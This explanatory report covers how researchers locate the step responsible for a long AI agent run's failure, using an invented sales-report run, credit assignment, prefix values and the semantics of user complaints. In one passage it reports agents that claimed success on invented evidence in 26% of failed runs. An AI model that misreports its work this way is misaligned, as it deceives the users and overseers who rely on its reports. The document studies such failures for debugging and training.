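# Locating the faulty step in a long AI agent run from a person's spoken or written complaint

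## Agent runs, complaints and the problem of assigning blame

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, or token, from everything before it. An LLM agent is an LLM that can use tools to run code, search files, open web pages or send messages, and that uses the results to decide what to do next. There is no settled definition of an agent, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the working definition of an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, distinguishes agents from chatbots by delegation. A chatbot's user asks a question and reads a reply, whereas an agent's user hands over a task of many steps and gets back a program, a document or a changed file.

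The agent works in a loop. The model reads the request and everything that has happened so far, writes some reasoning and picks an action. Ordinary software then carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model reads again. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of information in each step: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and the observation that came back. The full ordered record of the steps, from the request to the final result, is the trajectory, or run. Research on failures usually treats "run" and "trajectory" as synonyms, but Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) uses "run" for one stretch of work and "session" for the transcript of messages and tool calls.

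Researchers use different conventions to divide an agent run into steps. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for tracing an agent's failures from user feedback, counts a tool call and its result as one step and a passage of reasoning as a separate step. Other researchers count only tool calls, or only the model's turns. Step counts from different sources are therefore roughly comparable at best.

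### How long runs have become

With that caution, the counts are large. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs from coding, travel planning, web browsing and similar tasks, with an average of 156.3 recorded steps and a median of 145. The average was 22.2 in Who&When, the 2025 benchmark that started much of the research on locating faulty steps. In *WeaveBench* (2026), agents operate a computer through both its screen and its command line. Their best attempt at each task took a median of 76 tool calls, with a range of 14 to 471. One of the longest coding sessions in the benchmark *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) had 27 user messages and more than 1,000 agent steps.

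Everyday sessions are shorter. Across some 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each prompt set off about ten actions on average and sometimes over a hundred, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). A typical session had about four such exchanges, or roughly forty actions. Early in 2026 the median exchange lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. But people are handing over bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task worth more than eight hours of an experienced person's time rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run, in which a team of 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours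 on a single mathematical proof.

The person in charge sees only part of a long run. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of exchanges compared with 5% for beginners, and the most common reason for interrupting is to supply missing technical context or a correction. Johnston and colleagues found that more than a tenth of Codex users have three or more agents working at once at some point in each week. A complaint about a long run may therefore come from someone who watched some of it and glanced at the rest, or who saw only the result.

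### A run with a mistake in it

The following run is invented, and simple enough to keep in mind. A user asks an agent for a report on the company's 2025 sales by region, in euros. The agent takes 48 steps. The ones that matter are these:

| Steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6–10 | The agent searches the file store and finds two similar files |
| 12 | It opens the file with the 2024 figures |
| 20–22 | It searches for exchange rates |
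| 23 | It applies the rates correctly |
| 26 | It prints some of the data, with dates from December 2024, and carries on |
| 40 | It writes the table of sales by region |
| 48 | It delivers the report |

The other steps are routine and introduce no error of their own. Afterwards the user says: "It went wrong after the search."

Nothing in this run crashes. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but Huo and colleagues observe that an agent can fail silently and go on to a wrong result. The file at step 12 opens normally and contains sales by region, as the agent expected. The conversion at step 23 is correct for the figures used. The table at step 40 presents the converted figures accurately, but they are for the wrong year.

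Real runs go wrong in the same way. In steps 73 to 77 of a travel-planning case from Zhang and colleagues, the agent noted several places to stay and mistook each nightly price for the price of the whole two-night stay. It used that figure in later steps to plan and check the trip. In one of those steps it corrected a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities but left the lodging total unchanged. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) gives a visual example, although the recording shows a person working rather than an agent. To test automatic judges, the paper pairs the recording with a slightly different request, for a logo with a triangle. Somewhere in the 115 steps the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports the design as requested, and the finished image looks plausible.

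An agent run can continue long after a mistake. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, a median of 48 steps followed the one that their annotators held responsible, and in 28.4% of the runs more than 100 steps did. The invented run, with 36 steps after the wrong file, is an easy case by that measure. A person or a program has to rule out those later steps, even though some may have nothing to do with the error.

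### One score for forty-eight steps

A developer who wants the agent to do better next time has to change the model, commonly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. In an LLM agent, that is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the text so far. The agent attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. The score, called the reward, often comes only once for agents, at the end of the run, such as 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one.

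Dividing that single number among the actions that led to it is the problem of credit assignment. The simplest method does not divide it at all. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, gives the example of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the training procedure compares the rewards. In the usual form, attempt *i* out of *G* receives an advantage

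A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G),

where R_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation. The advantage sets the direction and the strength of the adjustment, and every token in the attempt gets the same one.

Suppose the agent tries the sales report eight times and gets it right three times. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each successful run has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failed run about −0.77. If the run in the table is one of the failures, step 12, which opened the wrong file, and step 23, which did its conversion correctly, both receive −0.77.

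Comparing many attempts can still pick out a bad action that no single attempt identifies. A correct conversion also occurs in the successful runs, where it gets +1.29, and if it occurs in all eight runs, the positive and negative pushes cancel. The agent opens the 2024 file only in failed runs, so the penalties for that action add up. Zhang accepts that this crude method works for shorter runs, but it gets worse as runs grow. Agents now take from ten to more than a hundred turns and often produce or read several hundred thousand tokens, and one wrong call at turn 3 then puts the same penalty on dozens of sound actions after it.

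The opposite problem is that a real mistake may hardly affect the score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an account of how the company trained its coding model, describes a run in which the agent calls a tool that does not exist, receives an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The bad call makes almost no difference to the final reward. Cursor's engineers still wanted to train the model not to make such calls, but they found the final reward a noisy signal of where in a run something had gone wrong.

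Process supervision trains a model on judgments of individual steps as well as of the final result. These judgments may come from people, tests or a process reward model, which is trained to score each step.

The user asked for one sales report, got one, and made one remark about it. In ordinary use like this, nobody has judged each step, and there aren't eight attempts to compare.

### More than a score, less than a step number

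Jiang and colleagues argue that marking a task as failed judges the whole outcome and gives little evidence about any particular problem in the run, whereas a user who corrects a value, rejects a reply or points out a missing action gives evidence about something specific. They also warn that the problem a user reports may be only the place where an earlier error became visible. In their example, an agent reuses a wrong assumption about a parameter in one calculation after another until the error shows in the final recommendation.

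Huo and colleagues advise organisations to give users a way to report unexpected behaviour and to match each report with the run it concerns. This matching is mostly bookkeeping. The harder task is grounding, which means linking the words of the complaint to the step or steps they concern. How well can a remark that gives no step number identify the right step, and is that reliable enough to correct or train the agent on the result?

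If each of the 48 steps in the invented run is equally likely to be at fault, identifying the faulty one takes log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits of information. Knowing that the report is wrong provides none of them, since that is equally true whichever step is at fault. How much "after the search" provides depends on which search the user means. If the user means the file search, which ended at step 10, and "after" covers every later step, 38 steps remain and the phrase provides log₂(48/38), or about 0.34 bits. If the user means the exchange-rate search, which ended at step 22, 26 steps remain and the phrase provides about 0.88 bits.

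The second reading leaves fewer steps to search, but it also rules out step 12, where the agent opened the wrong file. A program that interpreted the remark as being about exchange rates and searched only the remaining 26 steps could not find the mistake, however well it analyzed them. A program that interpreted the remark as being about files would still have most of the run to search.

People who say "after the search" usually mean soon after it, rather than any time up to the end of the job. A window of five steps would provide about 3.3 bits of useful information, but the window's length is unclear from the remark. With a short window, it also matters even more which search the person meant. Steps 11 to 15, which follow one search, include the wrong file, while steps 23 to 27, which follow another, include the correct conversion and the December dates.

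The dates also make it unclear what the user means by "went wrong". Perhaps the user was following along, saw "December 2024" at step 26, a few steps after the agent had looked up exchange rates, and remembered that as the moment of trouble. The remark would then be an accurate report of where the trouble showed but a poor guide to where it began. Or the user read only the finished report, recognised last year's totals, and inferred that the agent had found the right files and then mishandled them. In that case the remark is a reasonable guess about the cause from somebody who never saw step 12. The wording fits both explanations, and it leaves out the year, the detail that would have led most directly to the file. A user who said "these are last year's numbers" would have given no position in the run but would probably have been more helpful.

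Each reading of the remark calls for a different correction. If step 12 is at fault, the agent should learn to check which year a file covers before using it. If step 26 is at fault, it should learn to stop when the data contradict the request. That habit is useful and would have saved this report, but it would not correct the careless choice of file. If the developer takes the remark to mean the first step after the search for exchange rates, the training will target step 23 and make a correct currency conversion less likely.

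## What makes a step the one to blame

A person who says the sales run "went wrong" could mean the wrong file at step 12, the overlooked dates at step 26, the table at step 40 or the finished report at step 48. Researchers also differ on which step to look for, so each candidate needs its own name.

### Five candidates in one run

The first false step is the earliest step that states or does something incorrect, whatever its consequences. In the sales run it is step 12, although that depends on what the agent could have known. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in agent runs for a benchmark called Traverse. Under their rules, a step is an error only if the agent commits to something rather than just looking, the choice is wrong given the evidence available at that moment, and it leads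 away from any path that could still solve the task. If the two file names showed their years, choosing the 2024 file was an error. If they did not, it was reasonable to open one of the files to look, and the mistake was starting to use its figures without checking the year.

The decisive error is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Who&When, defines this formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from replacing the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, keeping everything before it and adjusting what follows. The decisive error is the one at the earliest *t* for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

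Several steps can pass this test. If the agent had noticed the dates at step 26, it could have gone back for the right file, so steps 12 and 26 both pass. Zhang, Yin and colleagues choose the earliest, step 12, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does the same. *DeFA* (2026) instead uses an LLM to pick the decisive error. The LLM rules out steps where no correct alternative was feasible, then compares how directly the remaining steps explain the failure. In one of the paper's examples, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system outputs the resulting count at step 19. The LLM picks step 16, as the human annotators did.

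The point of no return is the step after which success is no longer realistic. This definition needs a threshold for how likely success must be to count as realistic. After step 26 the agent might still reread its work and notice the year, but probably won't, and after step 40 it almost certainly won't.

The first visible sign is the first step where the record shows that something is wrong. If nothing about the file showed its year earlier, that is step 26, and only a reader who knows that the request was for 2025 can see the problem there.

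The manifestation step is the step that shows the user the wrong result, whether or not it caused it. Here it is step 48.

| Term | Question it answers | Sales run |
|---|---|---|
| First false step | What was the earliest mistake? | 12 |
| Decisive error | What is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run? | 12 |
| Point of no return | When did success stop being a realistic prospect? | 26 or 40, depending on the threshold |
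| First visible sign | Where does the record first show trouble? | 26 |
| Manifestation step | Where did the user get the wrong result? | 48 |

Benchmarks differ in which entry in this table they count as correct, so the same answer can be right on one and wrong on another. *DCFA* (2026), another attribution method, contrasts Who&When with AgentErrorBench, which covers mistakes that set off a cascade of errors, and with TRAIL, which lists every error in a run.

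### The chance of success, step by step

The test for a decisive error relies on an imagined run, in which someone corrects the mistake and everything afterwards goes well. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, use real runs instead. They restart the agent many times from intermediate steps of a failed run and count how often it succeeds. (Developers also use reruns of this kind to label steps for training.)

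Let h_t be the history of the run up to and including step *t*, π the agent, B the number of steps it may take in all, and Y the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The prefix value is

V(h_t) = Pr[Y = 1 | h_t, π, budget B − t],

the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from that point with the steps it has left. Before the first step, V(h_0) is simply the agent's success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run of T steps, V(h_T) is 0. The drop at step *t* and the responsibility share of that step are

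Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t) and ρ_t = Δ_t / V(h_0).

The shares of a failed run always sum to one. Adding up the drops gives

(V(h_0) − V(h_1)) + (V(h_1) − V(h_2)) + … + (V(h_{T−1}) − V(h_T)).

Each value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is V(h_0) − V(h_T). In a failed run V(h_T) is 0, so dividing the sum by V(h_0) gives 1.

Suppose the agent gets the sales report right in 80% of attempts. Once it has opened the wrong file, it still succeeds 30% of the time, because it sometimes notices later that the year is wrong. Once it has missed the dates, it succeeds 5% of the time, and once it has written the table, it never does.

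| Step | Value before | Value after | Drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 26 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |

If the value does not change anywhere else, the other 45 steps have a share of zero. That includes the correct currency conversion at step 23, which GRPO penalized as much as step 12.

Shen and colleagues place the point of no return at the earliest step from which they can be confident that the value stays at or below 0.15. With exact values, that would be step 26 in the sales run. With estimates, it may be later, because the researchers require 24 continuations that all fail, and an agent with a 5% chance of success fails 24 times in a row only about 29% of the time.

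A step can be wrong without causing a drop in the chance of success, because the drop compares what the agent did with what the same agent does on average from the same position. Suppose the agent worded its file search so badly that the 2024 file came out on top, and it nearly always opens the top result. Its chance of success would fall at the search, and opening the file at step 12 would barely lower it further. A reader who marked step 12 would still be right that the agent opened the wrong file there.

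### What the reruns found

Shen and colleagues tested an agent built on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check each repair. The agent attempted every task eight times. The researchers took failed runs only from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times, because when an agent almost never solves a task, its chance of success is already too low to fall much further.

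To restart from a given step, they reran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the computing environment and checked every result against the recording. They then gave the agent its own messages up to that step and let it continue. They first ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that, then added more where the value seemed to fall. This produced an average of 331 continuations for each of 47 failed runs.

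Four OpenAI models also read each run and marked the first mistake under the Traverse rules. The researchers could compare the agent's success rate from just before and just after 95 different marked steps. The rate did not fall at 64 of them (about two thirds), fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at only four. A human annotator with a background in software engineering did somewhat better, but the rate did not fall at five of the ten marked steps that the researchers tested. With a weaker agent and 60 more failed runs, the rate did not fall at 63% of the steps that the models marked.

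For example, in a run on the plotting library matplotlib, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from the end of step 5. At step 6 it ran a harmless file search, reasoning that the bug must be in a different part of the program, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. Three of the four judges blamed step 17, where the agent first set out its wrong diagnosis in full. The other blamed step 49, a test run that passed.

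In most of the study's runs, the step with the largest drop also looks harmless. The agent was only reading something at that step in 81% of the runs, and it was editing a file in 6%. The judges, however, put 31% of their marks on edits. Part of this mismatch comes from the question they had to answer, because the Traverse rules exclude a passive look at the environment, although they allow a judge to mark the thought that goes with it.

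The two-thirds figure does not mean that two thirds of the marks were mistaken. Of the judges' 162 marks, 43 came after the point of no return, when the agent's chance of success was already close to zero and could hardly fall further. Small falls in the chance of success are also easy to miss. With 16 continuations on each side of a step and a success rate near 0.3, the difference has a standard error of about 0.16, so a true fall of 0.1 would appear as no fall more than a quarter of the time. But noise of that size cannot explain why so few marked steps showed a large fall, so the marks are a poor guide to where these agents lost most of their chance of success.

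Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest estimated drop, but this count is weaker evidence because the estimate may pick the wrong step. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves with a known largest drop, it found the exact step in 28% of attempts and came within three steps in 47%.

Prefix values also depend on the agent and its step budget. A better agent might notice the wrong year far more often, and then the same choice at step 12 would lower the value less. In ten runs, the researchers repeated the first round of continuations with the full 100 steps instead of the steps remaining. The largest drop moved by more than three steps in four of those runs.

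The need to replay a run is a harder limit. Of 94 runs that the researchers tried to reconstruct, 70 replayed exactly, and the rest printed random tokens or other values that changed each time. These were coding runs in a sealed environment, which is close to the easiest case for replay. Nobody can put an agent back at step 12 if it has since sent e-mails or if the sales database has changed. The method also needs an automatic test of the result. SWE-bench supplies one, but there is none for a one-off sales report.

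### How long a mistake stays hidden

Annotators can label runs that nobody can replay. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed command-line agent runs, which used seven models, most from 2025, and three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people checked each run and settled the labels. They marked the decisive error, the step at which the run became unrecoverable, and the first observable sign. "Unrecoverable" means only that the annotators saw no successful recovery afterwards, a weaker claim than a measured chance of success near zero.

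The median failed run had 27 steps. Half the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, half were unrecoverable by about step 12, and half had shown a sign of trouble by about step 16. The median run had only one step in which the agent could recover. This is smaller than the gap of about five steps between the first two medians because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. In 39.1% of the runs the agent had no step in which to recover, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

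The cause also came early in the other studies. Shen and colleagues found the largest drop a median of 28% of the way through the run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from Who&When, that fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the wrong result came a further 67% of the run later.

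One of Zhao and colleagues' cases is much like the sales run. At step 2 the agent ran a command to move into a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had committed to building a website in the wrong folder. It wrote pages without an error until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository and got a message that there was no repository there.

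An error can go unnoticed even when the record contains evidence against it. Wang and colleagues found such evidence before the wrong result appeared in 68 of their 95 runs, and the agents acted on it in only seven. A Claude model made these annotations, and the researchers don't report checking them against human judgments. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with human-checked labels. Error signals were about as common in failed runs as in successful ones (72% and 74%), but agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. The December dates at step 26 are one such signal.

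Another reader may not do much better while the run is in progress. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of runs and asked whether each had already become unrecoverable. It caught 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. The wrong year in the sales report is an error of this type, and nobody can recognise it without seeing the request.

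In 26% of the failed runs, the agent made the failure harder to see by claiming success on invented evidence, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after the step where the run became unrecoverable. A user who catches the fabrication will have a justified complaint about a step that did not cause the failure.

### Errors that an agent repairs

Agents also make many mistakes that do no lasting harm. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error followed by a recovery in 71% of successful runs, while Rahman and colleagues report that agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs. These figures are closer than they look because they have different denominators. Zhao and colleagues had 610 successful runs, so 71% is about 433. Adding their 1,184 failed runs gives about 1,617 runs with an error, and agents recovered in 27% of them.

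If the agent had written at step 3 of the sales run that the company's financial year starts in April, then corrected itself at step 5 after reading the company calendar, the first false step would be step 3, but the decisive error would still be step 12. Prefix values can reflect both the mistake and its correction. If the value fell from 0.80 to 0.60 at step 3 and returned to 0.80 at step 5, those steps would have shares of 0.25 and −0.25, and the shares of the whole run would still sum to one.

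People looking for the decisive error sometimes mark one that the agents later repaired. Wang and colleagues compared the step they identified as each failure's origin with the step humans had labelled in the 88 Who&When runs. In 11 runs the origin came later than the label, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different fault caused the failure. In 37 the origin came earlier, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on.

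### Two errors that share the blame

The sales report would have been right if the agent had avoided either the wrong file at step 12 or the missed dates at step 26. Under the rule, step 12 alone is the decisive error, and only because it came first.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a joint cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so N is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

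*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) applies the measure to a forest fire with two possible causes, lightning and a dropped match. If the wood is wet and the fire needs both, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If either is enough, each has a degree of 1/2. The failure in the agent's run likewise needed both step 12 and step 26, so each has a degree of 1. The responsibility shares for the same two steps, 0.625 and 0.3125, are portions of a whole, but degrees of responsibility are not. Halpern calls the measure naive because it only counts the other changes, and he suggests variants that give them different weights.

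Suppose the agent also used the wrong exchange rates at step 23, and either error alone would have spoiled the report. Correcting only the rates, or only the wrong year's file at step 12, would not save the run, so on a strict reading it has no decisive error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues allow the actions after the corrected step to change "to ensure correctness". If that includes repairing the exchange rates, step 12 is decisive again. But then correcting almost any earlier mistake, even a harmless one, would also count as saving the run, and the decisive error would be little different from the first mistake.

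By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the wrong file and the wrong rates each have a degree of 1/2. Prefix values, however, depend on the order of the faults. If the agent never recovers from the wrong file, the value is already 0 after step 12, so the wrong rates at step 23 can't lower it further and have no share of the blame. A developer who relied on these shares would leave the agent's handling of exchange rates uncorrected. Runs with a second, independent fault are not rare. Wang and colleagues recorded one in 34 of their 95 runs, although eight of these second faults were breakdowns in the surrounding software.

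Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which also depends on what someone knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the agent had two files that looked identical, its choice at step 12 would have a degree of blame of 1/2, ignoring any chance that it would notice the year later. Chockler and Halpern add that what someone should have known may matter more. A doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug in ignorance may still be to blame for not checking. The agent could have learned which year the file covered by checking the dates inside it, so by that standard the blame for step 12 is close to 1.

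### Omissions and slow declines

At step 26 the agent printed accurate data and failed to react to it. A definition of the faulty step that requires an incorrect statement or action may therefore miss step 26. Counting omissions may flag far too many steps, because the agent didn't check the year at any step from 13 to 48, and a check at almost any of them could have saved the report.

Halpern discusses the same problem using the example of a patient who stays ill because his doctor forgot to treat him. Ninety-nine other doctors in the hospital did not treat him either, so under a bare counterfactual test they are all causes too. Halpern excludes them by adding the norm that a doctor treats the patients assigned to him and not those of others. In the sales run, step 26 stands out because a careful worker who saw those dates would have compared them with the request. The annotator has to supply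 that norm of careful work. Halpern concedes that one can dismiss any claim that something was a cause by choosing the norm.

Prefix values need no such norm, because they put the loss wherever this agent's chance of noticing drops. The location still depends on how the researchers divide the run into steps. In the sales run, step 26 includes both the printed dates and the agent's decision to carry on. If these were separate steps, the value would probably stay at 0.30 when the dates were printed and fall only when the agent carried on.

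Other runs have no single large loss. Shen and colleagues divide the largest drop by the sum of all the drops and call a failure a cliff if the result is at least 0.5 and an erosion if it is lower. The sales run is a cliff, at 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. Of the 47 failed coding runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions. In one erosion, a run on the mathematics library sympy, the agent succeeded in 6 of 8 continuations from step 5. The success rate then fell over about twenty steps while the agent pursued a mistaken idea about the bug. The run passed the point of no return at step 28, but two of the judges marked step 34, where the agent applied its repair. Rahman and colleagues also found failed runs without a single decisive mistake, which they call diffuse and leave out of their analysis of first mistakes.

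### Whether to name one step at all

Blaming a single step gives a developer somewhere to start, and *DCFA* argues that the decisive error is the most practical one to repair. There is also some reason to favour an early step. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong, so many later errors may be consequences of an earlier one. They also trained a small model, Scout, on labels marking the first mistake in a run. When they used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate on a benchmark of command-line tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The labels therefore seem to help distinguish good runs from bad ones, even if many do not mark the step where the agent's chance of success dropped.

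Judges' marks are less useful for deciding when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues calculated the effect of having a controller stop the agent and restart the task. Restarting once a new attempt was clearly worth more than continuing would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at a judge's mark would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the judges also found mistakes in runs that went on to succeed.

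*DoVer* (2025), a debugging method for multi-agent systems, tests several possible faults rather than choosing one step in advance. It edits the run at each suspected step and reruns it to see whether the result improves, on the grounds that many failures can be repaired in more than one way. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a graph of the errors in a run. Each error can be a root, a consequence of an earlier error or something that made an earlier error worse, and has a high, medium or low repair value according to whether fixing it alone would prevent the failure. Anomalies that did not contribute to the failure, such as a needlessly repeated search, appear separately. In the sales run, step 12 would be a root and step 40 a consequence. Step 26 could count as something that made the error at step 12 worse, but fixing step 26 alone would still have saved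 the report.

Naming a single step describes a failure well if the chance of success drops suddenly at that step, but poorly if it declines gradually over many steps. For a complaint, it would be better to keep several steps with their weights, at least until there is evidence to choose between them. Shen and colleagues propose a similar change for programs that search for the fault. They would score each program by how much of the lost chance of success lies at or near the step it names. If the reference is step 12, a program that names step 26 scores zero for exact-step accuracy, but would score 0.3125 if measured by the loss at step 26 alone. A program that named the currency conversion at step 23 would still score zero.

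## What "it went wrong after the search" can mean

A complaint can help set those weights, but only after someone works out what its words refer to. "It went wrong after the search" has four parts, each of them ambiguous. "The search" is a landmark, an event that the user expects the listener to recognise. "After" relates the trouble to that landmark. "It" is whatever had the trouble, and "went wrong" is the user's judgement of it.

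"It" could be the report, the agent or the job as a whole. If the user means the report, the trouble can hardly begin before step 40, where the agent writes the table. If the user means the job, it could begin anywhere. "Went wrong", unlike "was wrong", describes a change, so it suggests that things were right until then. Suppose the agent misread the request at step 2 and looked for the 2024 figures from the start. The agent was then wrong before the search as well as after it, so a user who knew about step 2 would probably not say that it *went* wrong after the search.

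"The search" could mean either of the run's two searches, and it is also unclear where the file search ends. Some people would say it ends at step 10, when the agent has its list of results. Others would say it ends at step 12, when the agent has picked a file and opened it, so they would place the wrong file choice within the search rather than after it.

### Where "after" begins and ends

In 1983 the computer scientist James F. Allen listed every way in which two stretches of time can relate to each other. There are 13. One stretch can precede another with a gap between them, meet it without a gap, overlap it, start it, finish it or fall during it. Each of these six has an inverse, and the thirteenth relation is equality. Four cases from the sales run show how much depends on where the search stops:

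| The search | The step | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Files, steps 6–10 | 12 | The search precedes the step |
| Files, steps 6–12 | 12 | The step finishes the search |
| Files, steps 6–10 | 8 | The step falls during the search |
| Exchange rates, steps 20–22 | 23 | The search meets the step |

"After" clearly covers the first and last rows. Whether it covers the other two depends on the point from which one measures, and philosophers and linguists have proposed different answers. In "Before and After" (1964), Elizabeth Anscombe treated the two words as claims about sets of times:

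A after B: some time at which A holds is later than *some* time at which B holds.

A before B: some time at which A holds is earlier than *every* time at which B holds.

Beaver and Condoravdi (2003) instead measure both words from a single point, the earliest time at which B is true. *Limitations of a modal analysis of before and after* (Ogihara and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) sets out this definition and criticises it, mainly for how it handles "before". For "after the search", both analyses give the same result: step 8 already counts, because the search began at step 6. Krifka's *Before and After without Coercion* describes another reading from Condoravdi's work, in which "after" begins only when all of B is over. On that reading, the first step after the file search is step 11. The choice of reading matters if the agent worded its query badly at step 7.

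Anscombe's definitions also imply that "before" and "after" are not exact opposites. If the agent was wrong from step 2 to step 48 and the search happened in between, the agent was wrong after the search, but the search did not come before the agent was wrong. *Tense, aspect and temporal order* disputes this conclusion and traces Anscombe's examples to ambiguities of tense and aspect. On either account, a speaker can truthfully say that the agent was wrong after a landmark such as the search, even if the trouble began earlier.

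None of these definitions limits how long after the search the trouble began, so the usual assumption that it began soon after must come from something else. Krifka explains a similar inference. "Within an hour, Mary knew the answer" suggests that she needed most of the hour, since otherwise the speaker could have been more informative by naming a shorter time. Likewise, a user who saw the trouble start when the agent wrote the table would probably have mentioned the table instead of the search. This kind of inference, which linguists call a conversational implicature, is not part of the meaning of the words, so the user can add "quite a while after, actually" without contradiction. The inference also fails if the user never saw a step closer to the trouble than the search.

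"After" commits the speaker to the landmark having happened, but "before" does not. Ogihara and Steinert-Threlkeld point out that "Mozart died before he finished the Requiem" is true although he never finished it. If a user says "after the search" and the record contains no search, either the remark or the program's definition of a search is wrong. But "it wrote the table before it checked the year" is true of the sales run, in which the agent never checked the year. A program that looked for the year check as its landmark would find nothing and might discard a valid complaint. In Krifka's analysis, which fits this case, "A before B" means that A is the case when B has not been the case, and the expectation that B will follow is only an implicature.

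### After the search, or because of it

People often mention an earlier event because they think it contributed to a later one, so a user who says "it went wrong after the search" may mean that the search caused the trouble. In that case, the steps to examine include the search itself, even though "after" literally refers only to later steps.

Both readings have some support in the sales run. The file search made the mistake at step 12 possible by returning two similar files, but the mistake was still the agent's choice between them. The exchange-rate search came before the conversion and did no harm. In Shen and colleagues' matplotlib run, the agent lost its chance of success at the search itself. If a user had said of that run "it went wrong after the search", a program that started reading at the next step would have missed where this happened.

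One way to tell the two readings apart is to ask whether the user would still complain if the search had returned only the right file. We can't tell that from the complaint's wording, so it is safer to keep the search steps as candidates with a low weight. In the sales run, this adds only five steps for the file search and three for the other search.

### Complaints that judge, instruct or describe

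Some of the more useful complaints don't give a position. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) separate three kinds of feedback by what each concerns. They collected the feedback from 104 pairs of people playing a ten-round game. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and pick up coloured shapes without knowing their values. The teacher, who could see the values, then sent chat messages.

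| Kind | Example from the game | What it concerns | A complaint about the sales report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | What the learner did | "This is wrong" |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | What the learner should have done | "You should have used the other file" |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | A feature of the objects | "These are last year's numbers" |

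Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive in 34% and imperative in 6%, with some rounds containing more than one kind. Teachers described more at the start and evaluated more as the learners improved. The researchers suggest that instructions were rare because putting the best route into words is harder than naming a good colour, so the 6% may be a poor guide to how often users of AI agents give instructions.

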